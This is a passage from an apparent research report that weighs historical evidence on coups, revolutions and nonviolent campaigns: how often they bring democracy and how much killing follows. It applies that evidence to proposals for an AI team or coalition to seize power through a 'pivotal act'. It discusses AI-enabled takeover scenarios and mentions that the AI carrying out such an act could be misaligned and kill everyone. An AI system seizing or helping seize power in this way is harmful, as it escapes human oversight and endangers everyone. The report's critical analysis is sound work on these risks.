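Suppose a plotter has an even chance of success and values an election at 0.5 and the current government at 0.3. If a junta has an 80 per cent chance of staying in power without an election, the coup is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the plotter acts and then tries to stay in power. If foreign pressure cuts the junta's chance to 40 per cent, the plotter would rather hold an election after the coup. The coup is then worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the current government, so the plotter does not act. If the current government were worth only 0.2, the plotter would act and then hold an election. Goemans and Marinov call this a "guardian coup" and give Turkey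 in 1960 and Portugal in 1974 as examples.

The model can explain why, after the Cold War, there were fewer coups and more of them led to elections. While the Soviet Union existed, Western governments sometimes helped coups and sometimes opposed them, and often cared more about which side the new rulers would take than about whether they held elections. Afterwards, the United States and the European Union made much of their aid depend on elections. After a coup in Niger in 1999, Major Daouda Malam Wanké promised the European Union early elections and asked it for money. Foreign aid paid for about 80 per cent of the government's operating budget.

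Goemans and Marinov tested this by comparing countries that depended heavily on Western aid with countries that didn't. Between 1991 and 2001, the chance of a competitive election in any given year after a coup was about 30 per cent in the dependent countries and 12 per cent in the others. If those chances stayed the same every year, 83 per cent of the dependent countries and 47 per cent of the others would hold an election within five years. But the chance fell with time, so a junta that didn't hold an election early became less likely to hold one at all.

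Countries that rely on aid differ from other countries in many ways, and one of those differences might be the real cause. But between 1960 and 1990, dependence on aid had no clear effect on when elections were held, which fits the explanation that donors later changed what they wanted. Many juntas with little to lose from donors also held elections (the 47 per cent), which suggests that something besides aid led juntas to hold them.

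Whether a junta keeps its promise also depends on who wins the argument inside it. General Muhammad Naguib, the formal leader of the Egyptian coup of 1952, said that recalling parliament would be one of the first measures. Nasser disagreed, pushed him aside and stayed in power. In Turkey in 1960, General Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian government and prevailed over younger officers who wanted more time to reform the country. An AI team could have the same argument, and its founder's promise would mean little if the founder lost.

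### Coups against dictatorships

Goemans and Marinov's figures combine coups against dictatorships with coups against elected governments. A democracy overthrown in a coup may return to elections quickly, but this only repairs some of the damage. A group of political scientists who doubted the encouraging findings therefore looked only at successful coups against dictatorships between 1950 and 2015, and sorted them by what came next.

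| What followed the coup | 1950–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| A new leader from the same ruling group | 32% | 10% |
| A new dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| Democracy | 12% | 40% |

Nigeria's 1975 coup replaced General Yakubu Gowon with Murtala Muhammad but left the ruling group and its rules unchanged. Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda created a new dictatorship. Niger's coups of 1974 and 1996 also created new dictatorships, but those of 1999 and 2010 led to democracy.

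These figures, like Goemans and Marinov's, show a large improvement after the Cold War. The sceptics questioned whether the coups had caused it. Military regimes have more coups than other dictatorships and also give up power more readily, so a simple comparison might make an effect of military rule look like an effect of coups.

To avoid this, the sceptics used a fixed-effects model, which compares each dictatorship with itself. They asked whether a regime was more likely to give way to democracy in the year of a coup or the two years afterwards than in its other years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between regimes, such as the country's colonial history or how the regime came to power. They found that successful coups made a new dictatorship more likely but had no clear effect on the chance of democracy.

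The political scientist Michael Miller objected in 2016 that the method discards many of the coups that turn out best. For example, officers might overthrow a dictator who has ruled for 20 years, govern for one year, hold free elections and leave. The sceptics' model treats the officers' government as a separate regime and drops it, because its only year is a coup year and there is no ordinary year to compare it with. The dictator's regime does have ordinary years, so it stays in the model, but it ended when other unelected rulers took over. The model therefore records a change from one dictatorship to another and leaves out the elections a year later.

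Comparing each country, rather than each regime, with itself over time solves this problem, because a country has plenty of years without a recent coup. Miller did this and found that democracy did become more likely after coups since the Cold War.

The sceptics replied that they had already published the same calculation, with the same result, in an appendix to their original paper. They still saw an advantage in comparing regimes, since two dictatorships in one country can have very different chances of becoming democracies. Both calculations supported their main result, that coups often bring new dictatorships. They also listed the 16 short-lived regimes that their original model ignored. Eight of these gave way to democracy, but four of the eight had begun with a coup against a democracy. The other four were Haiti after its 1988 coup, Guinea-Bissau in 2003, Niger in 2010 and Egypt in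 2011.

Miller's objection is a good one, because a model that ignores the quickest handovers is a poor test of whether coup leaders hand over power. But the four disputed cases are not very encouraging, because soldiers seized power again in all four countries, overthrowing elected governments in Haiti in 1991, Guinea-Bissau in 2012, Egypt in 2013 and Niger in 2023.

### How coups can help democracy and still usually fail to bring it

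Thyne and Powell (2016) are more optimistic in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*. They studied authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2008 and found that coups promote democratisation, especially in the countries least likely to democratise otherwise. They argue that new leaders need legitimacy and economic growth and can get both by holding elections quickly. They think failed coups help too, because a ruler who narrowly survives one learns that he must make real reforms to stay in power.

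By the sceptics' figures, only 6 per cent of failed coups led to democracy, and 3 per cent led to a new dictatorship. In most cases the regime stayed in power. Rulers can respond to a failed coup by arresting the people who might attempt the next one.

Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* covers all 227 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list, including coups against democracies. It groups governments into broad categories by their score on Polity, an index that runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Two years after the coup, 41 per cent of the countries were in the same category as before, 40 per cent were less democratic and 18 per cent were more democratic. In sub-Saharan Africa since 1990, more than a third had become more democratic.

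This is compatible with Thyne and Powell's result. They counted a country as democratising when its score rose from below 6 to 6 or more, so a dictatorship that became harsher didn't affect the count. Suppose ten dictatorships have coups and ten don't. Of the ten with coups, two become democracies and five become harsher, while of the other ten, one becomes a democracy and none becomes harsher. The coups have doubled the chance of democracy but done more harm than good, because they led to only one extra democracy and made five dictatorships harsher.

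The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone living under a dictator who will otherwise never leave might reasonably welcome a coup, because even a small chance of democracy is better than none. AI developers who are thinking about seizing power mostly live in democracies, so Thyne and Powell's result is less relevant to them than the risk of losing the democracy they already have.

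### Elections that keep the coup leader in power

*Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy*, from Oxford University Press, argues that elections are a poor sign of democracy because rulers can rig them and use them as "window dressing". In the countries that had coups after 1991, the average Polity score rose by less than one point over the next five years, on a 21-point scale. An average can hide large gains in some countries and large losses in others, but this one would surely have risen more if three-quarters of these coups had led to real democracy.

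Foreign pressure also varies. When the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013, the United States avoided using the word "coup", which would have triggered automatic sanctions. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered the new government 12 billion dollars. A junta with such backing has little need to please donors who want elections. International rules now call for returning ousted leaders to office and keeping coup leaders out of later politics, but governments have only partly followed them, as Tansey describes in *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm*.

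The African coups since 2020 look much more like the older pattern. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that from 2002 to 2020 the median coup leader handed over power after 22 days. By March 2026, none of the eleven successful African coups since 2020 had led to a return to civilian rule.

Coup leaders in Gabon, Chad and Guinea have held elections and kept power. Gabon's coup leader appointed himself transitional president and put loyalists in charge of drafting a new constitution. He then resigned from the army, ran in a rushed election and won more than 90 per cent of the vote. In Guinea, Colonel Mamady Doumbouya, who had seized power in 2021, won a presidential election in December 2025. Mali had not held an election five years after its August 2020 coup. Guinea-Bissau's soldiers, whose coup in late 2025 interrupted an election, announced a one-year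 transition.

In Goemans and Marinov's data, the coup leader remained in power after only about a quarter of elections. If the chance were still one in four, three coup leaders in a row would win only about one time in 64. Three elections are too few to prove much, and a selection effect makes the pattern look worse than it is. A junta leader who expects to lose can keep postponing the election, so the first to hold one are likely to be those who are sure of winning. However, voters in countries where the election keeps being postponed are hardly better off.

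Some of these elections may well count as competitive by Goemans and Marinov's definition. That measure worked when most coup leaders lost or didn't run, but it becomes misleading once they learn to win. So an election that the coup leader wins under rules he wrote shouldn't count as a good outcome here, even if it takes place within five years.

In surveys by Afrobarometer, a research network that polls people across Africa, 54 per cent said that the army may take over when elected leaders abuse their power. But most of those who would accept a coup want the army to give power back to civilians afterwards. Yekple and Mitkov argue that soldiers have lasting reasons to stay, because in government they can raise the defence budget, give their friends good jobs and protect themselves from prosecution. People who support a coup for one limited purpose usually can't control what the officers do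 next.

### Why some winners share power

Miller gives a more general explanation of why rulers accept democracy in Democracy Paradox's *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization* (2021), an interview about his book *Shock to the System*. He describes all 139 transitions to democracy since 1800, about 100 of which closely followed a violent shock such as a coup, a civil war or an assassination. The people who started the violence were fighting each other for power and were hardly ever trying to create a democracy. The winners were often so insecure that they had little to lose by sharing power.

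Miller's account of ancient Athens begins with a murder in a love triangle and continues with a Spartan invasion and a struggle between families returning from exile. The winner had popular support but wasn't sure he could rule as a tyrant. He set up democratic institutions and shared power with the people who had helped him win.

In 37 of the 139 transitions, a ruling party accepted democracy and then won power in democratic elections. Ten of these 37 also followed a shock. Miller takes the party's later win as a sign that it had expected to do well. In South Korea, for example, the military ruler's chosen candidate won a fair election and then governed reasonably democratically. In both kinds of transition, the rulers had little to lose, and pressure from protesters or foreign governments was usually the final trigger.

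Confidence of winning a free election is seldom enough to make a dictator hold one. Miller thinks that Vladimir Putin and the Chinese Communist Party would probably have won a free national election at the time of the interview. But they could have lost the next one, and by then they would have given up some of their means of control. Popular dictators therefore have good reasons not to risk an election unless they see their hold on power weakening.

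The figure of 100 out of 139 doesn't show how often violent shocks lead to democracy, because Miller started with democracies and looked back at what came before them. Someone planning to seize power needs to know what usually follows a seizure. The sceptics' table shows this for coups.

Miller also found that democracies that emerge from shocks tend to be weaker and more likely to break down, especially in their early years. The instability that leads a junta to give up power can also destroy the government that replaces it, because the factions that fought over the dictatorship are still there and still hate each other. This helps explain why soldiers took power again in Haiti, Egypt, Guinea-Bissau and Niger.

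### Democracy after mass campaigns

Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that a country had a 57 per cent chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6 per cent after a successful armed one. Chenoweth named this as one of the study's three main findings in an interview with Spencer (*Civil Resistance Beats Violence*, 2013).

The way a movement wins can influence how its leaders govern. A big protest movement usually has to hold together unions, churches, students and political parties, none of which can give the others orders. Its members get used to bargaining, and they can go back into the streets if the new government breaks its promises. An armed group needs secrecy and obedience to survive, and when it wins, its commanders have an army and the defeated side may have nothing to resist it with.

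As with the success rates, some of the gap must come from the countries rather than the methods. Countries with strong unions and a fairly free press suit peaceful movements, and they would also have had a better chance of becoming democracies without such a movement.

Other researchers have found the same pattern using different approaches. Mauricio Rivera Celestino and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch (2013) found that nonviolent campaigns against autocracies made a transition to democracy more likely, particularly where neighbouring countries were democratic, while violent campaigns were relatively more likely to produce another autocracy. Markus Bayer, Felix Bethke and Daniel Lambach (2016) studied countries that had already become democracies and found that democracy lasted longer where people had used nonviolent resistance during the transition. This second result is harder to attribute to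 a few lucky elections soon after a dictator fell.

A successful peaceful uprising can still be followed by authoritarian rule. When Chenoweth spoke to Spencer at the start of 2013, Egyptians were expressing their political beliefs in public, which gave Chenoweth hope. The army took power that July. After its 2011 uprising, Tunisia remained a democracy until 2021, when President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. Tunisia would therefore count as a democracy five years after its uprising but not after fifteen.

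Nonviolent campaigns have a much better record than coups of producing democracies, which gives some support to Amodei's hope that AI could help citizens weaken dictatorships from within. However, Chenoweth warned that outsiders can't create a nonviolent movement and that their help can reduce its legitimacy and drive away participants. A campaign that people see as a foreign coalition's project might lose the advantages that help such campaigns produce democracies.

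### The long life of revolutionary governments

Social revolutions tend to produce unusually durable dictatorships. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, argues that the violence after the revolution is a large part of the reason. Revolutionaries who try to remake society quickly threaten landowners, religious leaders, the old army and often neighbouring states. Those groups fight back, and the counter-revolutionary war could easily destroy the new government, but a government that survives the war is much stronger for having fought it.

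Years of shared danger hold revolutionary leaders together, and anyone who breaks with them looks like a traitor. The revolutionaries build a new army and police force from their own supporters, which makes a coup less likely. They also destroy or take over the organisations that could later have led an opposition. The Bolsheviks, for example, came out of the Russian civil war with a loyal army and no serious rivals, and their party ruled until 1991. After the Iranian revolution of 1979, the eight-year war with Iraq helped the new rulers build up the Revolutionary Guards and crush their former allies.

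A separate dataset supports the finding about durability. *Research Interests* summarises Miller's study of every autocratic ruling party between 1940 and 2015. Parties that came to power through revolution or foreign imposition were the most durable, and those that came to power through elections were the least. The communist parties that the Soviet Union installed in eastern Europe, for example, held power for about 40 years and lost it soon after the Soviet Union stopped protecting them.

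Levitsky and Way's theory applies to the revolutionary governments that survive their wars, and some don't. The Khmer Rouge provoked Vietnam, which invaded and drove them from power in 1979, less than four years after their victory. A revolutionary government therefore has some chance of collapsing early and, if it doesn't, a good chance of lasting for decades. Neither outcome is good, and a lasting closed dictatorship counts as a disaster in this report.

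### What a successful prevention plan would resemble

A team that carried out a pivotal act would probably resemble the winners of a social revolution more than a junta, although it wouldn't have a mass following or necessarily want to remake society. If it survived the hostility of the world's governments, it would have a close-knit leadership, no rivals of equal power and enemies around the world. Levitsky and Way think these conditions make dictatorships last.

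Most of the reasons juntas held elections after 1991 wouldn't apply to the team. No donor could cut off its money, and a team that could defeat all the world's governments would have little to fear from protesters. In Goemans and Marinov's model, *β*, the chance of holding on to power without an election, would be close to 1. Miller's rulers accepted democracy when they were too weak to keep power or popular enough to expect to win elections, and the team would be in neither position.

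Soares could answer that his team wouldn't want power for its own sake. That matters because, in the model, people who value a free choice by humanity more than their own rule will give up power even if they could easily keep it. But the team would have seized power because it believed that one careless AI project could kill everyone, and a free humanity might elect a government that allowed such a project. The same belief would then justify refusing to hand over power, or at least delaying until the world seemed safe. Members of the team might also face prison once somebody else was in charge.

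The team might instead try to hand over everything except control of AI. Augusto Pinochet did something like this in Chile. He lost a vote on his rule in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990, but he remained commander of the army until 1998, and his constitution limited what elected governments could do. This would be far better than permanent dictatorship. But a ban on dangerous AI needs inspectors, surveillance and the means to punish violators, and a group that controlled these would still have a great deal of power over the elected government.

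A democracy that uses an AI lead against other countries starts from a better position because it already has elections at home. Unless its leaders use the new weapons for a self-coup, voters can remove them at the next one without anybody having to give up power voluntarily. If the coalition chooses the other countries' governments, the closest match in Miller's data is a party imposed from abroad. The existing governments stay in place if the coalition only blocks their access to chips or sabotages a data centre under MAIM, or if countries sign a treaty. In those cases, the record of coups and revolutions is little help in predicting what happens to them.

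For a team that wins alone, the 25 per cent rate of elections from before 1991 is a better starting point than the 74 per cent rate after 1990, when outside pressure was strong. Someone more optimistic could use the 47 per cent implied for countries that depended little on aid, though those countries still faced other kinds of pressure. Both the 25 and 47 per cent figures come from juntas that were usually much less secure than a team with overwhelming AI would be, so the chance of a handover within five years is probably below 25 per cent. This is a guess based on distant comparisons, but there is even less evidence for Soares's expectation that competent people will give up power.

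Better evidence could change this judgement. Researchers could rate past coup leaders by how secure they were on the day they won, using the strength of rival factions, the size of protests and the need for foreign money. If secure leaders gave up power about as often as insecure ones, good intentions would look much more reliable. If several African juntas lost the next elections and left office, the record since 2020 would look more like a temporary setback to the pattern of the 1990s. For AI developers, the most useful evidence would come from leaders who, before taking office, had given somebody else the power to remove them. If such arrangements usually held after the leaders had won, a team that accepted one in advance would deserve more trust than a team that only promised to hand over power later.

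## How much killing follows

People usually call a coup bloodless if nobody died on the day. But new governments may later jail, torture or kill their opponents, and a few have killed civilians on an enormous scale. Deaths during the attempt, later repression and mass killing have different causes, so a low figure for one is a poor predictor of the others.

Mass killing here means that a government, or forces it directs, deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians in one sustained episode. The definition comes from *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018).

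### Deaths on the day of a coup

People die in just under half of all coup attempts. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on deaths in 377 attempts between 1950 and 2017 and tested what made some deadlier than others.

Coups by senior officers are less bloody than coups by junior officers and enlisted men. Singh's theory would predict this, since soldiers expect the army's leaders to win and so have little reason to resist them. Plotters who have agreed on everything in advance may only need to announce that they are in charge, without moving any troops, according to a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Captains usually have to seize buildings from people who may resist.

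Coups against military rulers are also less violent than coups against civilian dictators. De Bruin argues that a general in office can judge better whether the plotters will win, and cares more about the harm that putting them down by force would do. He can also expect better treatment if he loses. A ruler who expects prison or death has little reason not to order his guards to shoot. About one in three leaders who lose power in a coup is imprisoned or dies violently within a year, compared with one in fifty who lose an election, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*.

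Some rulers set up rival armed forces to protect themselves from the army. De Bruin found that this doesn't make coups bloodier.

These are only tendencies, and they can conflict. The failed attempt in Niger in August 2026 reportedly involved junior officers but targeted a military ruler, so one of De Bruin's findings suggests more violence and the other less. The figure of just under half also doesn't measure how many people die, because an attempt that kills one guard counts the same as one that kills hundreds.

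### Why a quiet coup can lead to violence later

Captain Dadis Camara took power in Guinea in December 2008, just after the country's longtime dictator died. Some Guineans welcomed him and hoped for more freedom. In September 2009, his security forces killed more than 150 people at a protest against the government.

The political scientists who doubted that coups bring democracy use Guinea as their example in an article for Good Authority. They compared repression in the year before and the year after each coup against a dictatorship. Repression rose after coups that created new dictatorships. Since the Cold War, it has fallen after coups that led to democracy. There was no clear change after failed coups or coups that only replaced the leader.

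The new dictatorships seem at least partly responsible for the increase in repression. Coups often happen in crises, which might have made governments harsher anyway. But failed coups happen in crises too, and repression didn't clearly rise after them. Jean Lachapelle's 2020 study also links coups to more repression, even when they remove an autocrat.

The same political scientists counted civilians killed by the state in the twelve months before and after 49 more recent coup attempts. Deaths fell in only one case, though they couldn't have fallen where no killings were recorded beforehand. The median change was zero, but deaths rose sharply in some countries, and so much in one that the researchers left it off their chart to keep the others readable. The researchers could not be statistically confident that killing generally increases after a coup.

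Whom the plotters overthrow also matters. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov found that in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920, repression increased most when the coup removed a left-wing government. They argue that such governments often have the support of organisations that can mobilise many people. A junta still has to deal with those people after it captures the president.

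A coup can be quiet on the day and still lead to violence, partly because soldiers avoid shooting at other soldiers, who can shoot back and may be in command tomorrow. Civilians who support the old government are less dangerous to shoot at, and they often don't start to resist until the coup is over. The Egyptian army removed President Morsi in July 2013 without a battle for the presidency. It then killed so many of his protesting supporters that Perkoski and Chenoweth list Egypt among that year's new mass killings.

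A pivotal act could also lead to violence later, when people tried to rebuild, even if Yudkowsky's imaginary machines destroyed the world's chips without hurting anyone.

### Mass killing during uprisings

Governments are much more likely to commit mass killing when an uprising is violent. Perkoski and Chenoweth identified 308 uprisings between 1955 and 2013. Mass killing occurred in 92 of the 135 violent ones (68 per cent) and in 40 of the 173 mainly nonviolent ones (23 per cent). When Perkoski and Chenoweth allowed for differences in goals and other factors, the risk was still about three times as high for violent uprisings.

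They think rulers are less afraid of unarmed crowds. A president who gives in to protesters can hope to survive, but one who fears that rebels will kill him may do anything to stay in power. Soldiers may also refuse to shoot unarmed protesters. In Serbia in 2000, police and troops disobeyed orders to fire on crowds demanding that Slobodan Milošević step down, often explaining that the protesters posed little threat. When a nonviolent campaign wins over part of the armed forces, the odds of mass killing fall by as much as 88 per cent.

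The comparison may exaggerate how much difference weapons make. If this list, like Chenoweth's earlier data, reflects a minimum of a thousand battle deaths, it leaves out small rebellions with few deaths. Armed rebels may also have faced harsher governments from the start. In Syria, 2,019 people died between March and August 2011, while the movement was still mostly peaceful. Another 3,144 died in the next five months and 8,195 in the five months after that, by which time both sides had turned mainly to violence. The early killing probably helped cause the armed uprising, which then probably led to more killing.

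Foreign help is associated with an even larger difference. Perkoski and Chenoweth report that mass killing is nearly 25 times more likely when foreign states support only the dissidents, 5 times when they support only the government, and 21 times when they support both. These figures make sense only as multiples of the odds, since a 10 per cent chance can't become 25 times larger. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those by 25 gives 25 to 9, or a chance of about 74 per cent.

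Some of this effect must come from foreign states getting involved in conflicts that were already very dangerous. But the finding also applies to nonviolent campaigns, which counts against Amodei's hope of helping citizens weaken dictatorships from within. Perkoski and Chenoweth recommend that outsiders share knowledge, such as how to stay nonviolent under attack, and that movements be wary of money or equipment from foreign governments. Giving people an AI adviser might count as sharing knowledge, though the dictator might see it as more than that.

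Perkoski and Chenoweth's study is less useful on coups because its text links recent coup attempts to more mass killing, while its list of the ten best predictors links them to less. The best predictor of a mass killing was another one in the previous five years. They suggest that a government that has already carried out one knows its troops will obey.

### Revolutionary leaders

Coup leaders mostly want to run the existing state, while leaders of social revolutions want to change the whole society. Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, tested whether this makes revolutionary leaders more likely to commit mass killings. Kim's data cover 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and count mass killings in which a government or its agents destroyed a substantial part of an ethnic, religious or political group. Forty-one such killings began in that period, 18 of them under revolutionary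 leaders.

| How the leader came to power | Share of all years of rule | New mass killings per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|
| By the country's normal procedures | 70% | 0.3 |
| Irregularly, but without a revolution | 17% | 0.8 |
| By leading a revolution | 13% | 2 |

Countries with revolutionary leaders also tend to have more wars and less stable governments. After allowing for these and other differences, Kim estimated the risk of a mass killing beginning in a given year at 1.3 per cent under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 per cent under any other. If those risks stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of at least one mass killing would be about 23 per cent under revolutionaries and 6 per cent under others. Kim found no clear difference in risk between leaders who took power normally and those who took it irregularly without a revolution, including coup leaders, once the other factors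 were included.

Kim gives several reasons why revolutionaries might be different. People who start revolutions tend to be strongly committed to an ideology and willing to take big risks. If they win, they have learned that violence works. They also tend to have the kind of loyal army and police that Levitsky and Way describe, so they have less reason to fear that their forces will refuse to kill.

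The risk of killing is high in the chaos just after a revolution, and it rises again after the leader has been in office for about six years. Stalin's collectivisation campaign and Mao's Cultural Revolution both began long after their revolutions had succeeded. Kim thinks such leaders may be disappointed by the gap between the society they have and the one they fought for.

Ideology seems to matter a great deal. Kim found a clearly higher risk only among revolutionaries with an exclusionary ideology, one with "some overriding purpose" that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain groups of people. Examples include strict Marxism-Leninism and doctrines of ethnic superiority. Preventing human extinction is an overriding purpose, and it could justify restricting AI researchers. But closing a laboratory is very different from killing the people who work in it, and nobody who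 defends a pivotal act proposes killing them.

Kim's results rest on only 41 mass killings, and on 32 in the analyses that allow for other factors. The definition of a revolutionary leader comes from a dataset by the political scientist Jeff Colgan. The leader must come to power through force or mass protest, and the new government must then make dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property, religion and official ideology. This is a problem because an observer on the day of victory can't know whether those changes will happen. Some leaders promise to transform everything but change very little, and Colgan's data would not count them as revolutionaries.

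Colgan found that revolutionary governments are more likely to use military force against other states. Kim cites research finding that they also tend to do better in these wars, partly because of the armies they build. The revolutionaries don't always start the fighting. For example, Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, the year after the Iranian revolution. Counts of civilians killed by their own governments leave out most of the deaths in such wars.

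### Cambodia, 1975–1979

The Khmer Rouge came to power after five years of civil war. They fought as part of a front nominally led by Prince Norodom Sihanouk, whom Lon Nol had overthrown in a 1970 coup. The front's published programme promised free speech, free elections and protection of private property, and said that Buddhism would remain the state religion. Shortly before victory, the front named seven leaders of the old government as traitors who deserved death.

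Someone who took these statements at face value would have predicted a few executions and then a coalition government under a popular prince. The Khmer Rouge's conduct in the countryside was a better guide. By 1973 they were forcing villagers in some areas into cooperatives and had already emptied towns they captured. Refugees described this at the time.

Khmer Rouge troops entered the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975. They immediately ordered everybody to leave, including hospital patients, and told many people that American planes were about to bomb the city. They also began executing officers and officials of the old government. Over the following months, the Khmer Rouge abolished money, markets and private property, closed schools and monasteries, and put nearly the whole population to work on collective farms.

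This gave them control over everyone's food. The leadership demanded about three tonnes of rice per hectare, far more than Cambodian farmers had normally grown. Local officials were afraid to admit they had missed the target, so many exaggerated their harvests. The state took its share based on the false figures, and people starved. The leaders blamed traitors, and interrogators tortured prisoners until they named accomplices, who were arrested and tortured in turn. Many of the later victims were members of the Khmer Rouge.

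Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people died under the Khmer Rouge. Some were executed, and the rest died of hunger, overwork and disease. Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, later told an interviewer that the regime had aimed to transform society and had failed because "the enemy's spies attacked and sabotaged us from the start".

Even an observer who knew the movement's real aims could not have predicted how many people would die. Communists had also promised to remake society in Cuba and Vietnam, but neither country lost a quarter of its population. Kim's average risk wouldn't have helped much either, since 1.3 per cent a year gives only about a 5 per cent chance that a mass killing would begin within four years. An observer who knew about the emptied towns should have put the chance much higher, but probably still wouldn't have expected what happened.

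The danger is that a team that had carried out a pivotal act might explain its failures as the Khmer Rouge did, even though it would have no reason to abolish money or make people grow rice. If it believed that one secret AI project could kill everyone, it might suspect sabotage behind every missing chip or unexplained use of electricity. It would be hard to persuade the team that it was wrong, because if no secret project was found, that could just mean the project was well hidden.

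### When a few cases contain most of the deaths

Suppose that nine seizures of power killed 0, 0, 0, 3, 10, 40, 200, 1,500 and 1,700,000 people. These figures are invented, but the last is close to the Cambodian death toll. The median (the middle number) is 10, and the mean (the total divided by nine) is about 189,000.

The median shows what usually happens, while the mean reflects how many people such events kill in total. But the mean depends almost entirely on one case. Without that case, the mean falls to about 219, while the median falls only to 6.5.

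A short record can therefore make seizures of power look much safer than they are. If one in a hundred leads to a catastrophe, a list of 50 has a 60 per cent chance of including no catastrophes. A researcher with such a list would report an average that is too low and couldn't tell from the data. The study of 49 coup attempts has a milder version of this problem, since the median change in deaths was zero but one increase was too large to fit on the chart.

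The real total is very uncertain as well. Between 80 and 200 million people have died in mass killings since 1900, according to *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard 2022). A few governments, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, caused a large share of these deaths. Most rulers who have seized power since 1900 killed far fewer people, so adding another hundred such rulers to the record would hardly change the total.

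### If the worst case is global

The Khmer Rouge could kill Cambodians and raid villages in Vietnam, but they couldn't kill people on other continents. The harm from a forceful prevention plan that goes wrong might have no geographic limit. The AI carrying out a pivotal act could turn out to be misaligned and kill everyone. A coalition could start a nuclear war by threatening a nuclear-armed rival, and a state could start one by bombing such a rival's data centres. MIRI's draft treaty also allows strikes on countries that never signed it, so prevention by agreement doesn't entirely remove this risk.

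Even a small chance of killing everyone gives a plan a high expected death toll. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, it kills 80 million on average, which equals the lower estimate for all mass killings since 1900 combined. If it killed nobody in the other 99 per cent of cases, its median death toll would be zero, and its advocates could truthfully call it almost certainly bloodless.

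A list of coups can show that the typical case is a bad guide to the worst one, but not whether the chance of a plan killing everyone is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a million. A country can eventually recover from a disastrous coup, and other countries can learn from it, but nobody could recover from or learn from a plan that had killed everyone.

Advocates of force can reply that doing nothing also risks catastrophe. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is almost certain in that case. The absence of a global AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence against him, just as 50 coups that killed relatively few people are weak evidence that the next one won't lead to killing on the scale of Cambodia's. Anyone who rejects a pivotal act because it has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone should be at least as worried by a 5 per cent chance that unrestrained AI development will do so.

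This is a good reply to people who want to leave AI developers alone. It is less effective against Critch or MIRI, who also want to stop dangerous projects. To answer them, an advocate of unilateral force has to show that force would reduce the danger more than the alternatives would, even after counting the danger that force creates.

Cambodia also provides an example in favour of force. The Vietnamese invasion that drove out the Khmer Rouge led to about ten years of occupation and guerrilla war, but it probably saved a great many lives. Vietnam attacked mainly because of Khmer Rouge raids across the border, which had already killed many Vietnamese villagers. A government that wanted to use force against an AI project would have to act before the project had killed anybody, with much less evidence that it was dangerous.

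## Which conditions separated good outcomes from disasters

Army officers overthrew the government of Portugal in 1974 and the president of Egypt in 2013, and huge crowds came out to support both coups. Portugal elected a parliament two years later. In Egypt, the security forces killed hundreds of protesters, and the general who had led the coup became president. If researchers could show which conditions led to these different outcomes, people who plan to use force could try to meet those conditions in advance, and everyone else could judge whether they had met them.

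### Does the method cause the outcome?

People choose a method to suit their circumstances, so the circumstances, rather than the method, may explain the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries that have just got rid of a dictator, half have strong trade unions. Eighty per cent of the countries with strong unions become democracies, and 20 per cent of the others do, however the dictator fell. Nonviolent movements brought down the dictator in 40 of the 50 countries with strong unions but in only 10 of the other 50. Democracy then follows 68 per cent of the nonviolent victories and 32 per cent of the other overthrows, even though the method made no difference.

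Researchers use controls to deal with this problem. In the example, they would compare only countries whose unions are equally strong, and the gap would disappear. A similar method, matching, pairs each country that had a nonviolent movement with the most similar country that didn't, and drops any country without a close match. Both methods can remove only the differences that somebody has measured.

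Jonathan Pinckney's *When Civil Resistance Succeeds* (2018) compared 78 regime changes that began with nonviolent resistance to 252 that began in other ways, such as a coup, a rebellion or reform from above. The old regimes in both groups had been about equally undemocratic, but 58 of the 78 (74 per cent) ended in democracy, compared with 74 of the 252 (29 per cent). Controlling for economic development, ties to the West, and the levels of democracy in the region and under the old regime changed the estimates only slightly, to about 70 and 30 per cent.

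So those four differences don't explain the gap, but something Pinckney didn't measure might. For example, if soldiers are unwilling to shoot civilians, a peaceful movement is more likely to win, and the next ruler will also find it harder to set up a dictatorship. His data also leave out every movement that failed to bring down a regime.

Comparing successful coups with failed ones partly solves this problem. Both happen in countries with discontented officers and a government in trouble, so if the countries later develop differently, the plotters' victory is a more likely cause. *Clouds with silver linings* (Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, 2023) found that without mass protest, a country's score on the 21-point Polity index fell by about one point in the year of a successful coup and hardly changed in the year of a failed one. Other factors could also explain some of the difference,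 since weak governments are easier to overthrow and senior officers win more often than junior ones. Together, the studies make it hard to believe that the method has no effect, but the size of the effect isn't known precisely.

### Crowds around a coup

Dahl and Gleditsch studied all countries from 1950 to 2019 to learn why some coups lead to democracy and others to harsher dictatorship. They suspected that the outcome depends on whether a large nonviolent campaign against the regime is under way or has recently ended. They used the dates of events to make sure that each coup or campaign came before the political change they linked to it. They also assumed that effects fade, so they gave each event a weight that halves every two years.

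Adding up their estimates gives these changes in Polity score in the first year:

| What happened | Countries that weren't yet democracies | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup, no campaign | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Campaign, no coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |
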